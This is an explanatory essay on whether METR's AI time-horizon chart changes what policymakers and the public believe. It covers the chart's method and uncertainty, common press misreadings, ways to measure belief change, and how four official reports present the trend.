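# Do AI trend charts change what policymakers and the public believe?

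## What the charts show, and what would count as a change of belief

An AI trend chart plots one measure of progress in artificial intelligence over several years, such as the computing power developers use to train a model, the score on a standard test (a benchmark), or the length of the tasks a model can finish. The best-known example plots task length and comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit that tests AI models. Newspapers print the METR chart and official reports draw on it. It is harder to tell whether the chart has changed what readers believe, because people can reproduce or admire a chart without changing their minds.

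### How METR makes its chart

METR published the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software and machine learning. For example, picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing financial trades takes eight hours. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks, making more than 800 recorded attempts that totalled 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no such timings.

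AI models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and for each model Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to that decline:

probability of success = σ( β × (log *h* − log *t*) )

Here *t* is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives one half when its input is zero. That happens when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR calls this the 50% time horizon and plots it as one point on the chart, above the model's release date. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which in the 2025 data was four to six times shorter.

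A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. A model's success rate can vary among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the running series, reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

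The chart usually has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. In the first published trend, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). Their series runs from GPT-2, at two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes. They also extended the line and projected that AI systems would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Most of the chart's power to alarm or excite readers comes from this projection, which they cautioned depends on the trend continuing and on the tasks resembling real work.

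### Where the series stands

METR has kept adding models, and the newest points are the least certain. In a note for METR nine months after publication, one of the paper's main authors cited an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. For the next model, Opus 4.6, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reported an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

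The widening follows from the method, because METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails to find where it fails half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

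*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is the latest update, published on 20 November 2026. It adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. For instance, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time on the earlier plot. That is the rate for recent models, while the rate for the whole period from 2019 to early 2025 is seven months. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, and one that doubles every four months grows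 eightfold.

Outside analysis has found the slope of METR's trend more robust than the individual points. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the timings as large as the normal spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias was not tested. If stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, the doubling time could change too.

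Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AIs hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. Readers can be fairly confident from the chart that the length of tasks AIs can do has grown exponentially for years, but not that a particular model can do twelve-hour jobs.

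### From a chart to a decision

A chart can affect a decision through several steps, and its influence can stop at any of them. Showing that each step happened requires a different kind of evidence.

| Step | Evidence that can show it | Evidence that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: a person sees the chart | Reading logs, recall questions, an experiment that displays it | The bare fact of publication |
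| Citation: a person uses the chart or its numbers in a text or speech | The text or transcript | Audience figures |
| Comprehension: a person knows what the points and axes mean | Questions with right and wrong answers | A correctly copied caption, or a claim to have understood |
| Factual belief: what a person holds true or likely about AI progress | Probabilities or dates, compared with those of similar people who did not see the chart | A citation count of any size |
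| Risk perception: how likely and how serious a person judges a danger to be | Ratings of specified harms | A right answer about the doubling time |
| Policy preference: support for or opposition to a stated measure | Answers about that measure, again with a comparison group | General worry about AI |
| Decision: a vote, rule or budget | The act itself, with drafts or testimony that tie it to the chart | A survey answer, or a chart in the preamble |

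Uptake means that a chart or its numbers appear in a report, hearing, speech or news item. It is the easiest thing to find because it leaves a public record. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople kept reposting screenshots of the chart on X. It also quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who wrote that for many people the benchmark was their first introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. The reposts are good evidence that people saw the chart but poor evidence that it changed their beliefs, since people tend to share charts that support what they already think. Wang's remark does bear on belief, but it is one engineer's impression of what other people think.

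The later steps can also happen without one another. Two legislators may both accept that task lengths double every few months, but one may want the government to restrain AI developers while the other wants it to help them stay ahead of foreign rivals. A third may think about AI more often, a change in salience, without changing any opinion about it. An official may also cite the chart because it supports a policy they already favour, in which case the chart did not lead to the decision.

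### How far a chart should move a reader

Belief change here means a measured difference in what a person thinks is true or likely, caused by seeing the information. Judging whether a change is large or small requires some idea of how much change the evidence warrants.

Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to the claim that by 2030 AI systems will complete month-long software projects on their own. She sees the METR chart for the first time and judges that such a trend would be three times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. Her initial odds are 1 to 9. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, she should multiply those odds by three, which gives 3 to 9, or 25%. Her probability has more than doubled, but she still thinks the claim is probably false. A yes-or-no poll would miss this change because it would record "no" both times.

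If she stays at 10%, she may have ignored the chart, or she may have known about the trend for a year and already included it in her estimate. In the second case, she is right not to change it. It would be a mistake to raise her estimate every time she saw the same trend. A reader who went from 10% to 25% after seeing the line in a newspaper, and then multiplied her odds by the same factor of three when she saw it again in an official report, would reach 50% without having learned anything new.

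Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes something close to this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He was responding to a separate METR report on how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, not to the time-horizon chart. He wrote that the report had led many people to expect faster progress, but that he had made only minor changes to his own views because he had made the major ones earlier. An interviewer who met him that week would have found his views almost unchanged, though he was hardly inattentive or sceptical.

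Finally, the reader may have looked carefully and found the evidence weak. If she thinks the chart would look nearly the same whether or not the claim were true, her factor is close to one. A factor of 1.2, for example, moves her from 10% to just under 12%. Ramez Naam argues for this kind of judgment in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. Using data from Google and OpenAI on their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas extrapolating METR's series gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long.

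Part of that gap arises because METR's task lengths resemble the times of outside contractors, who Kwa and colleagues found took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. That AI agents are improving is less in doubt than how capable they are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam and the chart's defenders disagree about whether the growth rate on automatically marked tasks carries over to work without such marking. Naam thinks the real-world rate is much slower. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier tasks in their collection but improved on them at a similar pace, although even those tasks were neater than most jobs. A reader who agrees with Naam should change their beliefs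 very little after seeing the chart.

An outside observer cannot tell a reasoned judgment that the evidence is weak from motivated reasoning, the habit of weighing evidence to fit an attitude one already holds. To distinguish between the explanations, a researcher has to ask what the respondent believed beforehand, whether they had seen the chart, what they think it shows, and how much they trust it.

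### Measuring the movement

Cotra's essay is a rare written record of a reader changing her mind. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. On 5 March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Because she recorded her numbers in advance, the comparison doesn't depend on her memory of what she used to think. But she works at METR, and other news in those seven weeks may also have influenced her. We can't tell from her case alone how much of the change came from the estimate.

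Survey experiments deal with this by randomly assigning respondents to a treatment group that sees the chart before answering or a control group that does not. With enough respondents, the two groups are similar in other respects, so the difference between their average answers estimates the chart's effect. If the control group saw nothing, that difference combines the effect of the information with the effect of showing it as a chart. Researchers can isolate the effect of the visual presentation by giving the control group a paragraph containing the same numbers.

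Respondents can also guess what the researcher hopes to find and adjust their answers to match, which is called a demand effect. Asking about the speed of AI progress right after showing a steeply rising line makes this likely. Researchers can reduce the effect by asking the question in a later survey with no visible link to the first, or by paying respondents for accuracy where a correct answer exists. Asking for respondents' beliefs before showing them the chart lets researchers measure how far each person moved, but it also hints at the study's purpose.

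An answer given a minute after seeing a chart may reflect little more than what is fresh in mind. Legislation takes months, so it matters whether the effect lasts. Showing that it lasts requires interviewing the same people again weeks later, without showing them the chart again. Even then, the people who agree to return may differ from those who drop out.

Finally, a study can be too small to find an effect that exists. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. For two equal arms of *n* people each, it is approximately

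2.8 × √(2/*n*)

in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely answers spread around their average. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the conventional 5% test of significance, and 0.84, for 80% power, which means that the study would detect a true effect of this size four times in five. With 1,000 people per arm the result is about 0.13 standard deviations, or roughly 6 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly. With 50 per arm, a realistic number for a study of officials, it is 0.56. To halve the detectable effect, a researcher needs four times as many people.

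For the reader who started at 10%, the sample size given by the formula depends heavily on the strength of the evidence. If respondents' probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 points, a move from 10% to 25% is 0.6 standard deviations, and about 44 people per arm are enough to detect it. A reader who found the chart weak should move by roughly two points, and detecting that requires about 2,450 people per arm.

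The more widely a chart has circulated, the more participants a study needs to detect its effect, because more of them are likely to already know the trend. Suppose the chart would shift the beliefs of people new to the trend by 0.15 standard deviations, but 30% of the people in each arm already know it and do not react. The average effect falls to about 0.105 standard deviations. A study with 1,000 people per arm, which would be large enough if everyone were new to the trend, would then miss the effect more often than the conventional limit of one time in five.

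## The METR chart in the press

METR announced its first results in March 2025 in a thread on X that described a "Moore's Law for AI agents". The original Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a microchip doubles at a steady rate, which it did for more than fifty years. Anyone can repeat the comparison without knowing what METR's tasks are. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis noted that METR's researchers had not claimed their findings applied to tasks in general, but that social media users had. Marcus and Davis saw no tweets mentioning that a trend in software might not hold for other kinds of thinking.

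The best-known press pieces date from early 2026, and most of them warn readers against misreading the chart. In February MIT Technology Review ran Grace Huckins's "This is the most misunderstood graph in AI". Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report of 25 February, said the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had turned technology watchers' excitement into something closer to panic. On 17 March the journalist Derek Thompson wrote in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (2026) that a measure that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision".

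In April the New York Times profiled METR, and Bloomberg's finance podcast Odd Lots interviewed two METR staff members for *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). MIT Technology Review covered the chart again in November, when METR updated it. According to Newsroom America, the magazine repeated that people had often misinterpreted the original chart.

### Who uses it, and for what

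*How do you measure an AI boom?*, The Star's reprint of the New York Times profile, gives the fullest account of who uses the chart. AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers study it for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up, or for confirmation of what they already think. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the longest horizon. Optimists cite the chart as proof that machines will soon match skilled people at most things, while people worried about safety cite it as proof of coming disaster. The profile also reports that chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments, but it names none of them and doesn't attribute the changes to the chart.

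Journalists make their largest claims about the chart's effect on investors. The profile in The Star says it is perhaps "only a slight exaggeration" that the chart is holding up the global stock market. Coast FM mentions markets that move on small changes in AI assessments, and one of the Odd Lots hosts said that people were basing a lot of investment decisions on METR's charts. None of them cites a trade, a fund or a share price. The most concrete evidence is the host's recollection that the second comment in a Reddit thread about the Opus 4.6 result asked how to invest in OpenAI. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the hosts that investment firms do not contact METR very often, but this is weak evidence against the claims because firms can use a public chart without contacting METR. METR's announcements are timestamped, so an economist could check whether AI shares move in the hours that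 follow, but none of these reports cites such a check.

The coverage hardly mentions policymakers. The New York Times profile describes them as people METR hopes to inform in time for them to make good decisions. When the Odd Lots hosts asked Painter whether he dealt most with policymakers, investors or AI companies, he said the companies, because METR needs access to their models. He added that the companies spend more time than government does thinking about what the most advanced systems can do. Later he said that METR talks to a lot of governments directly. So officials have probably seen the chart, but these pieces do not name one who has used it.

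### Four misreadings

The most common mistake is to read the time horizon as the length of time a model can work alone. One Odd Lots host admitted on air that when he first saw the figure of 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6, he assumed the model could work for that long and come back with an answer. METR rejects this reading at the start of its FAQ. In a limitations note by one of the original paper's main authors, METR (2026) adds that AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do. The New York Times profile describes the human timings correctly, but introduces them by saying that people really wanted to know how long AI agents could work before getting stuck.

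Another mistake is to assume that the chart's software tasks represent all work. The first myth on Thompson's list is that the chart measures AI's ability to take over every human job. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking. The limitations note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, told the podcast that growth rates across fields looked more alike than he had expected. If horizons for the screen tasks also doubled every four months, they would lag those for software by about two years. A reader who thinks the chart covers all work is therefore badly wrong about what AI can do now, and how wrong they are about 2030 depends on whether those growth rates hold.

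The third misreading is to treat 50% success as reliability. The profile in The Star reports the length of task that an agent could complete "reliably", but does not mention the 50% threshold. The publisher's description of the Odd Lots episode says the chart shows that Opus 4.6 can do a task that would take a human nearly 12 hours, but gives no success rate. Marcus made this misreading his main complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, after METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and many alarmed posts appeared on X. Some people said that Mythos had "broken" the chart because METR was running out of tasks the model could not do. Marcus replied that this was true only at 50%, and that the same tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%.

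In defence, Becker argues that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon and trails it by only about two doublings, or eight months. But the reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* concludes that METR's 80% figures are about ten times too long, because METR's model ignores how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. At four months per doubling, correcting this would add more than a year to Becker's eight-month lag. Some jobs need success rates of 98% or higher before anyone would automate them. According to the limitations note, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length to estimate a 99% horizon.

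People also leave out the error bars. The estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had an interval from under two hours to more than 20. The top of that range is eleven times the bottom, compared with about four times for earlier models. The forum comment *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* warned against reading much into that one estimate, because a somewhat lower value, well inside the interval, would put the doubling time since Opus 4, an earlier Claude model, at an unremarkable five or six months.

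Opus 4.6 had a bigger effect on the press, and METR's estimate for it was less stable. Thompson reported in mid-March that METR had put it at more than 14 hours, whereas the April pieces give 12. METR (2026) had corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves on 3 March, after its announcement but before Thompson's essay, which probably explains most of the difference. The estimate was uncertain even without the mistake. David Rein of METR wrote on X that when METR called the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it". His colleague Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing a single task could have turned an estimate of 14 and a half hours into eight or 20.

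### How far should the chart move anyone?

The writer Nathan Witkin thinks the METR chart should not change anyone's mind. His essay against it circulated in January 2026. In the version in Transformer, he first questions how realistic the tasks are. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of METR's original tasks. He then asks what the models might have seen in training. Of the 35 groups of tasks he could trace, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks.

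He mainly criticizes the human timings. For 97 tasks that cover most of the chart's range, METR had 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. It found the engineers largely through its employees' professional contacts and paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, though it added bonuses for finishing quickly. Becker conceded on Odd Lots that he would have liked a hundred timings per task and perhaps better engineers, but he argued that these changes would make little difference to the trend. If better engineers took half as long, every horizon would halve, the doubling time would stay the same, and models would reach any given level four months later.

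That reply works if the errors are the same size for short and long tasks, and Witkin says they are not. A specialist can't pick out the right file much faster than an outsider, but might need only one hour for a job that takes the outsider eight. Correcting the timings would then reduce the times for long tasks more than for short ones and flatten the line.

Even in an extreme form, Witkin's objection leaves most of the long-run growth intact, but it could erase the recent acceleration that caused the excitement in February. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about 14 times in seven years, or once every 5.8 months. Suppose specialists would finish the longest tasks 18 times faster, which is the largest gap METR found between outside contractors and a project's own maintainers, while the shortest tasks took as long as before.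 The horizon would then have doubled about ten times, or once every 8.2 months. The same correction changes the recent trend much more. In the 35 months from GPT-4, which had a four-minute horizon in March 2023, to Opus 4.6, the doubling time rises from 4.7 months to 10.5.

The limitations note comes close to admitting this. Its author stands by the long-run slope and the projection to month-long tasks. But he passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler's check doesn't settle this, because it left open whether the skill of the people METR timed varied with task length. The trajectories reanalysis adds that four different growth curves fit METR's data equally well. Under one, AI systems reach 125-year tasks between mid-2031 and late 2033, and under another,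 between mid-2028 and early 2032.

A reader commented on Witkin's essay that the chart clearly contains some signal, so it should change people's views at least a little, and also pointed to METR's results in other fields. In his reply on Transformer, Witkin maintained that the chart should not change people's views. He thought it was so noisy that revising one's views in either direction would be no better than tossing a coin. He dismissed the results from other fields because annotators had guessed many of the task lengths and AI companies were training their models for those tests too. His one exception was that somebody who doubted AI was getting better at software engineering at all could safely conclude from the chart that it was, but he didn't think anyone still doubted that.

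This exception matters a good deal here. Witkin is probably right that the people who argue about the chart online don't need it to learn that AI is improving. That is much less obvious for newspaper readers and legislators. Even a flawed chart can inform someone who hasn't followed the subject, so zero is too low for that person. Zero may be about right for a specialist who has already taken the long-run trend into account and is looking at one new and very uncertain point.

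### Readers and their reactions

Press coverage is good evidence of the chart's uptake. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, told the New York Times that METR's evaluations had "escaped containment from the Silicon Valley AI community", and a profile in that newspaper and an hour on a Bloomberg podcast support his claim. There appear to be no published figures on how many people read, heard or shared these pieces, no study of search interest in the chart, and no content analysis that counts how often it appears in AI news or how often the caveats appear with it. Nobody seems to have asked readers what they took away from the coverage.

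Without such data, even the direction of any effect is uncertain. Someone who came across the chart through MIT Technology Review's headline learned first that people misunderstand it, and may have come away less impressed by AI. The corrections may also reach fewer people than the chart. Thompson made the chart and his summary of its message free to read, but only subscribers could read his corrections after the first.

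The press offers anecdotes about people changing their minds. Coast FM reports that after the Opus 4.6 result a METR researcher wrote to his old college friends that he now felt very confident the future would be "totally insane and chaotic". Becker told Sky News that he had stopped paying into a pension since understanding the trend, a decision with financial consequences. On the podcast, he said he used to believe in the seven-month doubling time but came to accept his colleagues' four-month estimate because it had better predicted the models released since. In these cases belief did follow data, but the people involved all work at METR and see far more than the chart. Reporters also look for striking reactions, so they would be unlikely to cover readers who saw the chart and were unmoved.

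METR's own staff disagree about what the chart implies. The New York Times reporter asked its researchers for the chance that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of AI systems improving AI systems, would begin in 2026, and their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%. Outsiders could also choose which of METR's findings to believe. A randomised trial METR ran in 2025 found that AI tools made software developers 19% slower, although the developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. Sceptics took up that study as eagerly as enthusiasts took up the chart.

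Lee thinks the chart, and the Opus 4.6 score in particular, did a lot in early 2026 to foster the impression that AI progress was accelerating. He may well be right, but one of the Odd Lots hosts attributed the growing talk of human-level AI in those months to people having started using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and seeing for themselves how little help it needed. Both happened at the same time, so we can't tell from press coverage alone how much each contributed.

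## One trend line in four official reports

Between late 2025 and July 2026, four official publications printed figures on the length of the tasks AI can complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI's abilities and risks. Governments asked for such a review at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the group that writes it. In January 2026 the White House published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2026), in which the president's economists compare AI to the Industrial Revolution. Federal Reserve staff tabulated METR's values in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* on 17 July 2026.

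The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a series that applies METR's method to data from AISI's own tests.

| Report | Series | Success rate | Scale | Uncertainty shown | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | METR's software tasks | 80% in the chart, 50% in the text | Human working time | Caveats in the text | AI could do days-long software tasks by 2030 if the trend continues; no policy recommended |
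| Council of Economic Advisers | METR's software tasks | 50% | Ordinary scale, 0 to 6 hours | None noted | AI is changing very fast and America should lead |
| Federal Reserve | METR's software tasks, 25 entries | 50% | Hours of human working time | A note that 95% intervals are not shown | Presents the series with data on chips, investment, adoption and jobs |
| AISI | Its own cybersecurity tasks | 50% | Experts' estimates of human working time | Error bars "where applicable"; doubling time given as an upper bound | Governments need clear evidence on the pace; not a forecast |

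A legislator who sees the trend in all four reports has seen only two sets of measurements, METR's and AISI's. These are not fully independent, because AISI used METR's method and also supplies part of the secretariat for Bengio's group. If she already knows METR's data, only AISI's give her more reason to revise her beliefs.

### Half an hour or two hours

Bengio and colleagues chart the length of software tasks that AI agents complete with an 80% success rate. In late 2025 the best agents could do tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, and that length had doubled roughly every seven months. The task length for a 50% success rate appears only in the text, as just over two hours in one place and 2.5 hours in another. A model that succeeds on half of 2.5-hour tasks succeeds on less than a quarter of four-hour tasks.

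A few months earlier, the group had used the 50% threshold instead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in the October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, that the leading 50% horizon had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. None of the update's six charts plots the series. A minister's adviser who compared only the headline numbers, "over two hours" in October and "about half an hour" in February, might have concluded that AI had got worse.

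The two pairs of numbers also imply different speeds. Going from 18 minutes to two hours in a year requires a doubling every four and a half months. The February report compares half an hour with "under 10 minutes" a year before, and a doubling every seven and a half months would produce a threefold rise. The figures are rounded, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, but someone could still quote the same group to make progress sound either fast or slow.

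The February report uses the more cautious 80% threshold, but warns that 80% is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professional settings and that METR's tasks are neater than real work. These warnings appear in the chapter on future capabilities. A busy reader is more likely to see the list of key developments at the front, which states that agents can "reliably" complete some half-hour tasks, even though an 80% success rate means they fail one time in five.

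Bengio and colleagues also extend the line, writing that if the doubling continues, AI systems could complete tasks that take several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The 2030 figure depends heavily on the doubling rate. Starting from 30 minutes at the start of 2026, a doubling every seven months gives about 58 hours, or seven working days, at the start of 2030. A doubling every four months, the rate METR's staff were using for recent models by the spring, gives about 2,000 hours, or a working year.

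The Safety Report's seven-month figure was correct as an average for the whole period since 2019. The report used only evidence published before December 2025, and METR's original paper had only tentatively suggested, from six data points, that growth sped up in 2024. On 29 January 2026, five days before the report came out with the old rate, METR released new estimates after adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes the change as a move from growth of about 3.3 times a year to about ten times.

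Readers of the full chapter get more than a line. It includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, which considers all four plausible:

- Progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. AI systems quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they make things up and need a good deal of human help.
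- Progress slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did once researchers had found the easy ones. AI systems are useful assistants that can't readily learn new skills.
- Progress continues, as it did for decades under Moore's law. AI systems do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates, as DNA sequencing did between 2000 and 2020. AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks.

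If METR's trend continues, it fits the third scenario. Someone who sees only the chart could easily assume that this scenario is the expected one, but Bengio and colleagues write that experts have little consensus on which scenario is most likely. Reading about the scenarios may therefore leave someone less certain than seeing the chart alone would.

The group calls the policymaker's problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The chart is mostly relevant to the second danger. When abilities double every few months, waiting a year for better evidence is riskier than it would be with a slower technology. But a government can't learn from task lengths which early measure would work, and rules can become obsolete sooner when a technology changes fast. A reader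 can accept the trend and still reasonably prefer to wait. Bengio and colleagues recommend no policy, but advise governments to plan for several scenarios at once.

### Six hours on an ordinary scale

The Council of Economic Advisers redrew METR's 50% series, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, on a linear vertical scale from zero to six hours. GPT-4's four minutes take up about 1% of the height, so the line looks flat up to 2023 and steep in the last two years. Any series that doubles every seven months has this shape on a linear scale, because the latest seven months always fill the top half of the chart, whether it ends in 2021 or 2026.

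The Council used logarithmic scales for its charts of the computing power and money that go into training AI models, and those charts climb steadily. Both series have grown roughly exponentially, as has the one in the METR chart, but a reader who compared the three charts might think that AI's abilities had suddenly taken off while the resources behind them kept growing at the same rate.

The scale also left no room to show METR's uncertainty. An error bar for Opus 4.5, the last model on the chart, would be about three times as tall as the chart.

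The Council reports that task length has doubled "every 7 months for the past 6 years", citing METR's first announcement, from March 2025. But the chart next to this text runs to November 2025, and its later points rise much faster. In the Federal Reserve's table, the longest task length went from 0.34 hours for OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to 4.88 hours for Opus 4.5 fourteen months later, which means it doubled in less than four months. The chart uses an ordinary scale, on which growth with a constant doubling time and growth that is accelerating both curve sharply upwards. A logarithmic scale would have shown the line bending upwards, and a careful reader could then have questioned the seven months.

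Just before the chart, the president's economists caution that AI agents struggle to string together long sequences of actions and can't fully replace a remote executive assistant. But they then infer from the trend that AI is getting better at managing larger projects "on its own", which repeats the most common misreading in the press.

The Council mostly confines its analysis to "narrow" AI and leaves out artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do every intellectual task a person can. The estimates it collects of AI's effect on the size of the economy range from about 1% to 45%, and they assume that AI only partly replaces human labour. In the one model it cites without that assumption, by the economist Robin Hanson, the economy grows by 45% every year. The Council limits its scope because it wants to work with data that can be measured today, which is defensible.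 But the METR chart is one of the main reasons people give for taking artificial general intelligence seriously, and a reader convinced by the chart would have to look elsewhere for an analysis of it.

The report argues that the United States should win the AI race, but the METR chart does little to support that argument. The chart does not compare countries, and it includes two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The evidence for an American lead is that private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, and that the United States has about 74% of the world's computing capacity for AI. The METR chart supports only the premise that AI is changing quickly, and people who want to slow AI down start from the same premise.

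### What the missing intervals would show

The Federal Reserve table runs from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March 2026, with a note that 95% confidence intervals are not shown. Disclosing the omission is more candid than leaving the intervals out silently, but it doesn't help much because readers can't allow for the intervals without knowing how wide they are.

The omission matters most for Claude Opus 4.6, which the table lists at 11.98 hours. This is the least certain estimate in the table, but it is given to the same two decimal places as the others. METR's interval for it started at 5.3 hours, lower than the central estimates for four other models released between December 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5.2 (5.87 hours), GPT-5.3-Codex (5.83), Gemini 3.1 Pro (6.4) and GPT-5.4 (5.7). No other model in the table exceeds 6.4 hours, so those months look like a plateau without Opus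 4.6, but with it the best horizon more than doubles in less than three months.

Estimates for older models have also changed. The Federal Reserve lists GPT-5 at 3.38 hours, while METR had earlier reported 2 hours 17 minutes, probably because METR revised its tasks and curve-fitting in between. A reader comparing an old official report with a new one could mistake a revision for progress.

The Federal Reserve also publishes figures that rise much more slowly than the METR series. Between the end of December 2025 and mid-June 2026, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 19.8% among those with fewer than five employees, and from 30.3% to 38.5% among those with at least 250. A reader who sees all the figures has better grounds for a view about AI and the economy than one who sees only the METR series, which comes first. Whether the slower figures make people discount the METR series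 is an open question.

AISI measured cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in code, and asked experts to estimate how long each would take a person, so its task lengths are probably less exact than METR's timings. The length of task that models could complete half the time rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. AISI calls its doubling time of roughly eight months "an estimated upper bound", which means that growth may have been faster. The executive summary omits this phrase and says that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". The doubling is in task length, and a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at anything.

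Growth did turn out to be faster. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI calls the fitted curve an imperfect model, not a prediction or a fixed law.

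An official who learned "seven or eight months" from that winter's reports therefore learned a reasonable long-run average that was too slow for the most recent period. This complicates any attempt to measure belief change. A researcher who later asks the official how fast task lengths are growing might mark "seven months" as out of date, but the answer would still be good evidence that the official read the report and believed it.

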